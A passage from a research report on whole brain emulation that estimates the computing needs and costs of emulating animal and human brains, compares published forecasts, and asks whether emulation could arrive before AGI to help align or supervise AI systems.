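The human estimate therefore depends heavily on the number of synapses, which is uncertain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on a human-scale simulation platform, puts it at a thousand trillion. At 16 bytes each, that many synapses would need 16 petabytes, or 200,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The wiring diagram, which records where each spike goes, may need extra memory, because Zanichelli and colleagues describe their figures as the memory for the changing state of neurons and synapses. djbinder estimates that a human wiring diagram takes about 100 bits per synapse, or roughly 2 petabytes.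 If the 15–30 kilobytes do not already include it, the total could roughly double.

Neither model includes long-term plasticity, neuromodulation or glia. A more detailed model might divide each neuron into hundreds of compartments. Simulating individual atoms is infeasible, because even on powerful computers such simulations usually cover a few microseconds at most, while an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. The estimates cover only the computing needed to run a finished model. Fitting its parameters to data could also take a lot of computing, but Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much.

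### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

For a five-compartment human model, the report's data repository gives a processing requirement of about 14 quintillion operations a second, roughly 40 times the figure in the table. The difference probably comes from how the program updates synapses. The repository's figure assumes that it updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. Neurons in the cortex fire one to five times a second on average, so more than 99.9% of those updates involve no spike.

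An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Between spikes, the synapse's state fades along a known curve, so the program can calculate the current value in one step. djbinder estimates that this takes about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 operations a second for constant updating. If neurons fire once a second, the totals in quintillions of operations a second are:

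constant updating: 0.3 for neurons + 13.6 for synapses ≈ 14

event-driven: 0.3 for neurons + 0.017 for synapses ≈ 0.32

Zanichelli and colleagues write that the event-driven approach saves several orders of magnitude for every organism, even with five-compartment neurons. By these figures, the saving for the human brain is at most about 46-fold, because the neurons themselves still need constant updating. After allowing for overheads, djbinder assumes a 10- to 50-fold saving. The approach also greatly reduces how often the computer reads its memory, but not how much memory it needs, because the computer must store each synapse's state even when no spikes arrive.

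Zanichelli and colleagues compare the computing power needed to emulate a human brain with that of xAI's Colossus, one of the largest AI clusters, whose 100,000 GPUs have a theoretical peak of over 100 quintillion operations a second. djbinder objects that this peak relies on circuits built for multiplying large matrices, which are little use for the sparse, irregular calculations in a brain model. Without those circuits, Colossus could perform only 7–13 quintillion operations a second, slightly less than the model needs if it doesn't use event-driven updating.

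Few GPU simulation programs support event-driven updating yet, but neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, already work this way. Intel's Hala Point, the largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these machines would have enough neurons for a human brain, but providing 170 trillion synapses would take about 1,300.

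### The Fudan simulation

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have run a model with 86 billion point neurons, about as many neurons as a human brain has, on 14,012 GPUs (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*). Later assessments cite a 2024 version of the work. Each GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 224 terabytes. This is about 2.6 kilobytes per neuron, far less than the 15–30 kilobytes that Zanichelli and colleagues allow.

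To fit the model into this space, the team gave it relatively few synapses. They report 47.8 trillion, or about 556 per neuron, which Schons rounds to 600 and considers five to ten times too few. The model may actually have fewer connections than reported. Lu and colleagues gave neurons in the cerebellum an average of 100 inputs and other neurons an average of 1,000, which adds up to 23.9 trillion connections, or 278 per neuron. That is half the reported total, probably because each connection uses two types of receptor and the team counted them separately.

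The wiring came from MRI scans of Jianfeng Feng, one of the researchers. The team divided the brain into 23,863 small regions, with an average of about 830,000 model neurons in each region of cortex. They used the scans to estimate how likely neurons in one region were to connect with neurons in another, and the program chose connections at random according to these probabilities. The pattern of connections between the layers of the cortex came from studies of cats. Each connection had a random strength that never changed.

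The simulation took 65 seconds to compute one second of brain activity when neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The commonly quoted speed of 1/120 of real time therefore applies to the higher firing rate. Schons reports that the run covered about five minutes of brain activity, which would take between five and ten hours at these speeds.

Processing speed was probably not the limit, since the GPUs had a theoretical peak of 151 quadrillion operations a second, almost six times the 26 quadrillion in the table for a human brain made of point neurons. Lu and colleagues attribute the heavy demand on the hardware mainly to reading memory and sending spikes between chips. They placed strongly connected neurons on the same GPU, which roughly halved the heaviest traffic between chips, and sent messages between groups of GPUs through intermediaries.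 They estimate that ten times as many synapses would require about nine times as much hardware.

The simulation shows that engineers can run a network with as many neurons as a human brain across thousands of chips. It provides much less evidence that the network behaves like a brain. Lu and colleagues compared it with Feng's functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen as an indirect measure of activity in each brain region. When Feng was at rest, the model's signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones, but the team had adjusted the model to reproduce those same signals.

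A harder test used scans of one of the researchers rating pictures. The team fitted the model's activity only in a visual area and let it spread from there. The average correlation fell to 0.53 across the brain and was 0.35 in the brainstem. The team had also fitted the model using a network of only 200 million neurons, then applied the settings to the full network. They found that networks of different sizes could reproduce the scans equally well, so a good match does not show that the other 99.8% of the neurons contribute anything.

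The model is a simulation rather than an emulation because it does not learn, its spikes travel without delay, and its neuron-to-neuron wiring does not reproduce that of any actual brain.

The Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated a smaller area, the whole mouse cortex, in more detail on the Fugaku supercomputer. According to Dueweke, who wrote about the project for the institute, the model divided each neuron into many compartments and tracked the flow of ions and changes in voltage within them. Like the Fudan model at rest, it represented a brain that was not performing a task.

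### How fast a human emulation could run

djbinder estimates that a human emulation running in real time would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with 20,000 as the central figure. The estimate assumes event-driven updating and includes long-term plasticity, which roughly doubles the data for each synapse. The memo gives the total as 3–5 petabytes:

3–5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes ≈ 37,500–62,500 chips

The chips at the low end of djbinder's range would hold only 0.8 petabytes. To reach that figure, djbinder assumes that the program stores many values less precisely and deletes most of the synapses, starting with the weakest. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after so much pruning. Pruning could especially harm learning, since a deleted synapse can never grow stronger. Using chips with more memory is a safer way to reduce the number of chips. About 10,000 to 17,000 Blackwell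 Ultras could hold the full 3–5 petabytes.

djbinder puts the maximum speed at about five times that of a human brain. With 20,000 chips, each would handle 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds to update them once. In real time, an update is due every 100 microseconds. At five times human speed, the chips would have 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for synapses and communication. At ten times, they would have only 10 microseconds, less than the neurons alone require.

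This ceiling depends on the number of chips. With 10,000 chips, each update of the neurons would take about 23 microseconds, so the emulation could not reach five times human speed. With 40,000, each update would take less than 6 microseconds, and the emulation might exceed ten times human speed if the links were fast enough.

The calculation also assumes that the chips work at their theoretical peak, and the Fudan simulation fell far short of that. Its chips exchanged spikes once per simulated millisecond, and each round took 65 to 119 milliseconds to compute. djbinder's five-times-human speed would require a round every 20 microseconds, at least 3,000 times as fast, with more complex neurons and more synapses. Newer chips and event-driven software would close part of that gap. Chips could also exchange messages less often, because spikes take time to travel between neurons. If a spike needs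 a millisecond to arrive, chips can calculate ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds between exchanges. Real-time operation is a plausible engineering target, but nobody has shown that a model of this size can run even at a tenth of human speed.

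## Dates and costs the assessments give

In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion to the 2025 report, Schons sets aside no money for better chips because the AI industry and general progress in computing should supply them anyway. Forecasts of emulation therefore depend mainly on how fast researchers can record, map and interpret brains. Published dates for a human emulation range from 2028 to 2125, in large part because forecasters are answering different questions.

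### The estimates side by side

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) is the oldest modern forecast. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, repeats this many times and counts how often a result occurs. Sandberg's quantities included computing needs, funding, scanning technology and progress in neuroscience. The model gave a significant chance that emulation would arrive before 2064, if it is feasible at all. Emulation tended to arrive early when a coarse level of detail was enough.

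*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports the only forecast from a large group outside the emulation community, based on a survey of 312 neuroscientists.

The table counts durations from the year in which each source gave them.

| Source | Endpoint | Date | Cost | Funding assumed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | Human emulation | Significant chance before 2064 | Not given | An input to the model | Monte Carlo model |
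| Foresight Institute, McIntyre's talk, 2023 | Human upload | 2028 | Under $100 million for the scan | Not stated | One speaker's judgement |
| Foresight Institute, glia group, 2023 | Complete brain model with glia | 2073 | $3 million for a first attempt | Not stated | Group discussion |
| Foresight Institute, lo-fi group, 2023 | Lo-fi mouse | Not given | About $10 million | Not stated | Group discussion |
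| Rao, comparison, 2024 | Hi-fi human | 2034 | $2–4 billion | Not stated | Group discussion |
| Rao, comparison, 2024 | Lo-fi mouse | 2028 | Over $20 million | Not stated | Group discussion |
| Rao, comparison, 2024 | Lo-fi macaque | 2029–2030 | $100 million | Not stated | Group discussion |
| Rao, comparison, 2024 | Lo-fi human | 2031 | $1–2 billion | Not stated | Group discussion |
| Rao, lo-fi group's summary, 2024 | Comprehensive lo-fi human | 2044 | Not given | Not stated | Group discussion |
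| Rao, hi-fi group's summary, 2024 | Mouse data | 2026–2029 | $30–400 million for the map | Not stated | Group discussion |
| Rao, hi-fi group's summary, 2024 | Human data | 2029–2039 | Billions for the map | Not stated | Group discussion |
| Schons, 2025 and 2026 | Fly or fish emulation | 2028–2034 | About $100 million | Full programme | Interviews, trends, budget |
| Schons, 2025 and 2026 | First mouse map | About 2031 | $100–300 million | Full programme | Cost model |
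| Schons, 2025 and 2026 | Mouse emulation | Mid-2030s; cautiously, mid-2040s to mid-2050s | About $1 billion, perhaps ten times more | Generous at every step | Judgement from trends |
| Schons, 2025 and 2026 | Human emulation | Late 2040s; cautiously, late 2060s to late 2090s | Tens of billions, perhaps ten times more | Generous at every step | Judgement from trends |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | Fly or fish; human | 2029–2034; a few decades away | Not given | Not stated | Report on the 2025 project |
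| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025 | Worm; mouse; human | 2045; 2065; 2125 (medians) | Not asked | None specified | Survey |

### The workshop figures

Robert McIntyre of Nectome gave the earliest date. According to the Foresight Institute, he discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought that scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. Schons puts the price of a new light microscope at $0.5–1 million, so $100 million would buy 100 to 200 of them, with nothing left for staff or chemicals. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder's lowest estimate for scanning a human brain is 16,000 microscope-years, which would take that many microscopes 80 to 160 years. The estimate assumes that researchers can combine existing fast light-sheet microscopes with LICONN's method of preparing tissue. McIntyre also wanted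 to practise on simpler brains first, within the same five years.

At the same workshop, David Dalrymple assumed that advanced AI would arrive in about ten years and asked what sort of uploading project might fit into that time, so his ten years is not a forecast for emulation. Robin Hanson suggested that an age of emulations could begin in the next century. The group that gave 50 years for a model with glia wanted a physiologically accurate model of the whole nervous system. An emulation that treats glia crudely, or leaves them out, could arrive much sooner if it worked.

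Rao summarises the 2024 estimate for a high-fidelity human emulation as ten years and $2–4 billion. A more detailed comparison in the same document gives about ten years to develop the imaging, processing and translation technology, and about five years to construct the first emulation. If construction can't start until the technology is ready, the first emulation would take about 15 years and be finished around 2039.

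The price also looks low. It covers mapping the human connectome, collecting the functional data and running the emulation efficiently, which works out at 2–5 cents per neuron. Recent maps of small animals have cost about $100 per neuron for the connectome alone, so the estimate assumes that costs will fall more than 2,000-fold. Participants mentioned one possible shortcut, a purpose-built X-ray facility for expanded tissue at $10–20 million, but nobody has yet shown that this method can trace neurons.

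The comparison gives seven years for a lo-fi human model, while the working group's own summary gives 20. The 20-year figure is for "comprehensive" modelling, so the seven-year figure may refer to a first version that covers only some behaviour. Either model could turn out to be a simulation rather than an emulation, because the group wanted to avoid depending on low-level details.

### A fly or fish for $100 million

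Schons expects a well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years. The guide gave this interval in October 2025, Schons's essay repeated it in 2026, and the Allen Institute, where one of the 2025 report's authors works, repeated it that May. All three give the same forecast, but the dates it implies moved several months later between the first publication and the last. In the essay, Schons attributes the forecast to dozens of conversations with experts and to guesses informed by technological trends.

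The guide includes a budget:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 50 whole-brain recordings with perturbation, over three years | $25 million |
| Maps of the same brains with molecular labels | $50 million |
| Virtual body and experiments on neuromodulation | $10 million |
| Further experiments on how connections grow and disappear | No estimate |
| Further experiments on neuromodulation | No estimate |
| Computers | Negligible |
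| Reserve | $15 million |

The $100 million does not include estimates for the growth and loss of connections or for interacting neuromodulatory systems. Schons's definition of a "biologically faithful" emulation, which is stricter than the 2025 report's minimum, includes both. The figure is therefore a lower bound for meeting that definition, though it may be a reasonable total for a model that treats both crudely.

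The recordings and maps together come to $1.5 million per animal. The one existing dataset of this kind, from the ZAPBench zebrafish, has cost more than $10 million. Later datasets should be much cheaper, since that sum also paid for hundreds of failed attempts. But work on that one animal has taken about seven years so far, while Schons's budget provides for 50 animals in three years.

*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, an announcement on LessWrong, describes whole-brain recording in animals of this size as already feasible, but no such recording has met the report's own threshold. Recordings of the fish larva come closest. In the fly, Schaffer and colleagues (2023) could distinguish only about 1,500 neurons, or 1% of the brain. The fish is therefore the better candidate, and Schons's essay also names it as the most likely. Eight years is a defensible guess for a fish model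 that predicts activity and simple behaviour, but a fly model would first require solving the recording problem.

### The cost model for a mouse map

The 2025 project includes the Budget Guesstimator, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as a working cost calculator for emulation projects. Schons also built a budget spreadsheet for connectomes, in which users can change the assumptions and compare imaging methods. For a mouse, its central estimates assume:

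- a five-year project covering 500 cubic millimetres and 70 million neurons
- $50 million for microscopes
- 1,000 H100 GPUs for tracing neurons
- employment costs of $150,000 per person
- storage on the project's own premises, with backups and current compression
- a proofreading cost that varies between scenarios

Proofreading affects the total cost most. Schons estimates that with present methods it can easily cost 50 times as much as preparing, imaging and processing the tissue. Doubling the microscope budget would add $50 million, while doubling the proofreading cost at the bottom of Wellcome's range would add $7 billion.

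According to the guide, a mouse brain would have taken 226 years to process on 1,000 GPUs in 2022. Better algorithms and chips have since reduced this to one or two years, which is short enough for a five-year project.

Once proofreading is cheap, the number of maps matters a great deal, because the project has to buy its equipment before it makes the first one. Schons puts these initial costs at $150–250 million and the additional cost of each map at $30–90 million:

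average cost = (initial costs ÷ number of maps) + additional cost of each map

| Mouse maps made | Average cost per map |
|---|---|
| 1 | $180–340 million |
| 3 | $80–173 million |
| 5 | $60–140 million |
| 10 | $45–115 million |

The first row agrees well with the $200–300 million that Schons gives elsewhere in the guide for a first mouse map. The $100 million at the start of the later essay makes more sense as an average over several maps. Even at the lowest costs, a project would have to make three maps to bring its average down to that figure. Schons also suggests the average could fall below $50 million, which would take at least eight maps.

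Leading figures behind E11 Bio's barcodes are more optimistic, suggesting that $150 million and three years might produce several mouse brain maps. Schons's spreadsheet gives $300–500 million for several, although the most favourable settings could halve that. All these totals cover only the wiring diagram, not recording live mice or working out how the mapped neurons behave.

### From a mouse map to a mouse emulation

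Schons gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of $1 billion for a mouse emulation, conditional on success with a smaller animal. The estimate is not based on an itemised budget, and Schons warns that the true cost could easily be ten times higher.

In the guide, Schons expects whole-brain recording of mice to lag behind mapping by 20 to 50 years, so a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s would require inferring what most of its neurons do from their structure and molecules. There is some evidence that this can work from Holler and colleagues (2021), who measured synapses in slices of mouse cortex and then imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope. They found that a synapse's size predicts its strength, though strength is only one of the properties a modeller needs.

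Schons proposes training an AI system to make the inference, much as speech recognition systems learn from recordings paired with transcripts. Researchers would record two blocks of tissue in each mouse, each about a cubic millimetre, for about ten hours at 200 samples a second or more. They would then map the same blocks with molecular labels. They would take one block from a short list of repeatedly sampled regions, to allow comparison between mice, and the other from a new place each time until they had covered the whole brain.

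Schons measures data in cubic-millimetre-hours, the volume of tissue multiplied by the hours of recording. A feasibility study might need 50 to 500 cubic-millimetre-hours, from 5 to 50 blocks of one cubic millimetre each. MICrONS spent about $100 million on its cubic millimetre, but Schons thinks the price could fall to $0.5–5 million per cubic millimetre. The study would then cost between $2.5 million and $250 million, a range that includes Schons's budget of $50–100 million.

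Schons does not know whether a useful prototype would need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 cubic-millimetre-hours of recordings. The largest amount would take 1,000 blocks, together twice the volume of a mouse brain, and cost $0.5–5 billion. That cost alone could use up the whole budget for a mouse emulation. The proposed recordings are also far beyond current voltage imaging, which has captured about 300 neurons at a time in mouse cortex, while a cubic millimetre contains roughly 100,000.

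Zanichelli and colleagues argue that validated emulations of small animals will be important for justifying the large investments that mammal emulations require. If funders wait for a fish or fly emulation that arrives between 2029 and 2034, a mouse project would have only one to six years to finish by 2035. Schons's more cautious range, from the mid-2040s to the mid-2050s, is easier to defend.

### From mouse to human

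A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Schons reasons that if costs halve about every two years, as in Moore's law, closing a gap of roughly 1,000-fold takes ten halvings, or 20 years. If costs fall as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing did, it could take less than ten years.

Twenty years from the mid-2030s is the mid-2050s, which is later than Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. But the optimistic date also allows a human emulation to cost more than a mouse one. Suppose it costs $30 billion, or 30 times as much. The cost per neuron then has to fall by only:

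1,200 ÷ 30 = 40 times

At one halving every two years, this takes about 11 years and ends in the second half of the 2040s. The late-2040s date therefore fits an ordinary rate of progress, if the mouse emulation arrives on time and someone is willing to spend tens of billions of dollars.

At current prices for equipment and storage, Schons estimates that the first map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion, even with proofreading almost fully automated, and that each later map would cost tens of billions. Equipment and storage prices would have to fall considerably for the whole emulation to cost tens of billions.

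The project's publications also differ on how much a human map could cost and still be affordable. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* sets the threshold at $100 billion and projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would put a human map within the threshold at $86 billion. Schons's essay uses thresholds of $1 billion and $10 billion, and the lower one requires a price of about one cent per neuron. For comparison, Schons puts the Human Genome Project at $8 billion and the Apollo programme at about $300 billion in today's money.

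Schons gives two reasons for caution about the human date. Genetic engineering and extensive brain surgery, which make recording possible in animals, are largely unavailable in people. AI may also help less than people hope, because the work involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, chemical processes that take a fixed time, and laboratory skills that take years to learn.

### What neuroscientists outside the field expect

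Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran their survey from August to October 2024. They emailed two groups and paid those who finished. One group had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and 33 of the 273 people they reached replied. The other had contributed to COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 replied. In all, 230 people completed the survey.

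The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its responses are indistinguishable from the original's. Respondents then gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation of at least one worm, mouse and human would have existed. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
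|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The rows show how uncertain a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed. The human dates are also coarse, because the options after 2095 were 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". An answer of 2125 could mean any year from about 2110 to 2137.

Schons's optimistic dates are all earlier than the years by which the median survey respondent gave emulation even a 10% chance. Those years were 2045 for a mouse and 2075 for a human, while Schons's dates are the mid-2030s and late 2040s. Respondents gave a worm a 10% chance by 2035, by which time Schons optimistically expects emulation of a fish or fly, with hundreds of times as many neurons. Schons's cautious dates are closer to the survey's. The mouse range falls between the survey's 10% and 50% years, and the later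 part of the human range falls after the 10% year.

Respondents were more sceptical about the timing than about the possibility. Only about one in ten gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever being achieved. But they were doubtful about the kind of inference on which Schons's mouse date depends. The median respondent saw a 40% chance that an emulation based on a detailed map of one animal's brain, and recordings only from other members of its species, could even in theory reproduce that animal's long-term memories. With recordings from the same animal, the median estimate was 62%.

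The survey is a useful check, but not a strong one. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted took part. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people probably did not take part because of their views on emulation, but many may have known little about the technology. Some said the word "emulation" was ambiguous. They also answered before LICONN and PATHFINDER were published, and these publications might have led some of them to give earlier dates. Zeleznikow-Johnston and McKenzie, who helped run the survey, are closer to the field than its respondents. Zeleznikow-Johnston attended the 2024 Foresight workshop and joined its roadmap group, and the 2025 report thanks McKenzie for advice.

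### Why the dates are so far apart

Some of the earliest dates are for data alone. The 2024 hi-fi group's estimate of 5 to 15 years for human data doesn't include the time needed to turn the data into a working model. If both of Schons's mouse dates are right, the emulation would come about four years after the first map, which leaves little time to solve the translation problem.

Forecasters also differ on whether an emulation must reproduce a particular individual's brain. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals, and so to lack any individual's memories or personality. The survey's definition tied the emulation to the particular brain it was based on. A respondent who took that definition literally was forecasting something harder than Schons was, which could explain part of the gap between the late 2040s and 2125. Schons gives no date for an emulation that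 preserves a particular person.

An early date is also more believable if the emulation does not have to learn, because modellers can then avoid the slow processes that biologists understand least. Both of Schons's texts list plasticity as a requirement, but djbinder reads the forecast as one for a brain whose connection strengths stay fixed. The small-animal budget gives some support to that reading, since it has no figure for the additional plasticity experiments.

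The largest difference may be about money. Schons's optimistic dates assume generous funding for every intermediate step and no major setbacks, while the survey asked what respondents thought would actually happen. Both could be right. Suppose that a fully funded programme had a 50% chance of producing a mouse emulation by 2045, and that the chance of anyone funding it in time was 20%. The overall chance would be:

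0.5 × 0.2 = 10%

That is the survey's median answer for a mouse by 2045.

The projected costs are large compared with funding for basic neuroscience. *Press & Media*, a page on the 2025 project's site, puts that funding at about $0.5 billion a year worldwide. Schons's guide gives $8 billion over ten years, or $0.8 billion a year, excluding medical research on the brain. A mouse emulation at $1 billion would cost more than a year of that funding, and a human one at $30 billion would equal 38 to 60 years of it. Governments have paid for projects of that size, but those projects usually had thousands of staff and a clearer idea of how to reach the goal.

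### The forecasts at the end of 2026

McIntyre's five-year forecast runs out in May 2028. It will almost certainly be wrong, because nobody has yet imaged a whole mouse brain finely enough to trace its connections, let alone a human one.

The 2024 hi-fi group expected mouse data between 2026 and 2029. The US National Institutes of Health began a programme in 2023 that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Unless a private project moves much faster, a complete map will miss the group's window. The 2033 target also makes Schons's mid-2030s date for a mouse emulation look less likely, since work on the map might be only just under way by then.

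The lo-fi mouse emulation was expected to take four years and more than $20 million, which would put its completion in 2028. Foresight has probably paused or dropped its prize for that work. Eon Systems, the company behind the "uploaded" fly, has set a similar deadline for emulating a mouse, which is well before even Schons's optimistic date.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported basic models covering nearly all the neurons of the worm and the fly, but estimated that full emulations of the fish and fly were still three to eight years away. Neither the institute nor Schons names a funder for the $100 million programme. Paying for it would take a thousand of Foresight's AI safety grants, even at the top of their usual range.

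## Brain emulation set against short AGI timelines

Foresight pays for emulation research partly from an AI safety budget because its organisers hope emulations could make advanced AI less dangerous. For that to work, emulations have to exist while people can still decide how to build and control AGI.

### The argument for speeding up emulation

In its 2023 workshop report, the Foresight Institute described emulation as a way to create software that shares human values because it copies a human brain, without anyone having to write those values down or train them into a machine. Earlier discussions had generally assumed that emulation was a long way off, while nobody knew when AGI would come. When many people began to expect AGI sooner, some asked whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation. They hoped for differential technology development, in which protective technologies are sped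 up relative to dangerous ones. An AGI without human values might be less of a threat if aligned emulations already existed.

Participants suggested that emulations could supervise AI systems, provide feedback for training them and do alignment research. Emulations might also give people a competitive edge over AGI.

According to the organisers, the strategy requires that AGI not arrive extremely soon, that a concerted effort be able to speed up emulation greatly, and that this effort not create other risks or ethical problems. The strategy also depends on two assumptions they did not list. An emulation must keep the values of the person it copies, and it must be useful and cheap enough for someone to run it when AI is available.

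### How soon AGI might arrive

At the 2023 workshop, an informal survey asked participants how likely AGI was within 2, 5, 10 and 20 years. Their answers varied, but they tended to find short timelines plausible. The workshop report gives neither percentages nor the number of people who answered, so the survey gives only a rough sense of their views. Participants also disagreed about whether a single AGI would dominate or many would coexist. This matters because emulation developed after AGI would have a better chance in a world with many competing systems than in one already controlled by a single system.

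Lisa Thiergart, then at the alignment training programme SERI MATS, told the workshop that she had shortened her estimate for dangerous AI from ten years to five, or from 2033 to 2028 counting from May 2023. She cited technical considerations and concerns about alignment.

Measurements from 2026 make the shorter estimate look reasonable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It defines length by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's latest results in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original measurements showed the time horizon doubling every four months, and the update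 found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. In February 2026 the best model reached 14.5 hours. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, and if the four-month trend continued from there, models would reach that length after about 7.1 doublings:

14.5 hours × 2^7.1 ≈ 2,000 hours

7.1 × 4 months ≈ 28 months

That would be the summer of 2028, a few months before Schons's window for emulating a fish or fly opens.

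A model with a time horizon of a year on software tasks would still not be AGI. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, models did much worse on work that depends on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

But AI is already speeding up its own development. METR studied this at one leading company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive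 self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away.

Forecasters have also shortened their timelines. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

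The first of the 2023 conditions is therefore much harder to meet than it seemed then. Even if human emulation arrived in the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date, it would come before AGI only if AGI took more than another 20 years.

### How the case for emulation changed

By 2024 the organisers were treating timing as a problem. Rao lists "may take longer than short AGI timelines" among the risks of hi-fi emulation and gives a range of 5 to 20 years, which could refer to either hi-fi emulation or AGI. The same table describes lo-fi emulation as feasible within the shorter AGI timelines, which probably helps to explain Foresight's interest in a lo-fi mouse emulation. However, a lo-fi model does not have to reproduce the brain's mechanisms, so there is less reason to expect it to inherit human values. The working group on the new roadmap nevertheless said that emulation could produce superhuman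 entities that were "aligned by default".

The Foresight Institute made a broader and more cautious claim for its 2025 workshop. It called neurotechnology a "possible AI defense strategy" that, if breakthroughs proved feasible, might help people collaborate or compete with AI. It also hoped for insights into building more human-like AGI. On this view, emulation is one of several ways to prepare for AGI, and the argument does not depend on emulation arriving first.

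Zanichelli and colleagues give scientific understanding and the testing of medical treatments as motives before they mention AI. They say unnamed "others" hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align. Their report is technical and leaves out social questions, so its brief treatment of this argument is not evidence that all five authors had lost interest in it.

Schons took up brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but in 2026 was "less certain" that emulation would help, because AI was developing so fast. Schons now puts more weight on emulation as a scientific instrument that researchers could use to study how the brain solves computational problems and apply those solutions elsewhere.

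### Building an emulation after AGI

The most detailed argument that emulation would come too late is in djbinder's memo. The memo covers only the first transition to AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and leaves open whether emulations might be valuable later.

djbinder begins by arguing that AGI will probably come first. The memo puts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and broadly accepts Schons's dates for emulation. Spending on the scale of the AI industry, hundreds of billions of dollars, could change the order, but djbinder does not expect anyone to spend that much on emulation before AGI.

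The next step is that even superintelligent AI could not produce an emulation overnight. It could trace neurons, correct the map and design experiments almost at once, but the physical work would remain:

| Task | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| Growing neurons to study how they change | 1–3 months per batch |
| Scanning mice and testing the resulting emulations | Several months, at two months per attempt |
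| Preparing a human brain chemically | Several weeks |
| Imaging a human brain with 16,000 microscopes | One year |

Most of these tasks have to happen in order. Modellers need rules for how neurons behave before they can test a mouse emulation properly, and they need a working mouse emulation before they risk a human brain. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that fails to label an important molecule cannot label it afterwards. djbinder estimates that the work would take about six months if everything works the first time and someone spends roughly $10 billion on equipment. It would more likely take over a year, and a cautious team might want to practise on monkeys as well.

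Six months looks too optimistic even with $10 billion, because by djbinder's figures manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. djbinder estimates that the components for 16,000 microscopes would cost $1–2 billion, so $10 billion would buy enough for 80,000 to 160,000 and shorten the imaging to between five and ten weeks. But someone would have to build the factories first, unless AGI had already transformed manufacturing.

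djbinder also doubts that a superintelligence could avoid the problem by scanning a living brain. An emulation of a particular person requires petabytes of information about tiny structures spread through the whole brain. Light scatters before it gets far into the tissue, and MRI is far too coarse. The argument is persuasive for known methods, though djbinder admits to not having looked very hard for others.

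One reply is that AI could do much of this work before it becomes AGI. PATHFINDER has already cut the human labour of proofreading about 80-fold, and better AI could also help fit models to data. But the same AI also speeds up AI research. Suppose that, without help from AI, AGI would take another ten years and human emulation another 25. If AI doubled the pace of both, they would take 5 and 12.5 years, and AGI would still come first. Emulation would come first only if AI sped it up more than 2.5 times as much as it sped up AI research.

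AI seems unlikely to speed up brain emulation as much as it speeds up AI research. AI research consists largely of programming and experiments on computers, where software can often check the result, and METR finds models strongest on tasks of this kind. Emulation also needs surgery, chemistry and living animals, so Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole process as much as it shortens some of the steps. People can probably accelerate emulation, which was the second condition of 2023, but that isn't enough if AGI accelerates faster.

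### Running costs beside AI

An emulation also has to compete with AI on price, which Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, called the "economic parity challenge" at the 2023 workshop. According to the Foresight Institute, Cannell argued that the total cost of an emulation, including scanning, imaging and running it, must not exceed that of AGI. Cannell compared the cost of imaging with that of training an AGI, since both are large expenses that come before any useful work. Emulations might still be worth funding at a loss if they helped make AGI behave well, after which AGI would take over the work.

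djbinder has estimated the running cost. If a human emulation needs 20,000 H100 chips, and renting each one costs $2 an hour, then:

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

At one to five times human speed, an hour of the emulation's thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000. djbinder assumes a senior professional costs $200 an hour, so the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much.

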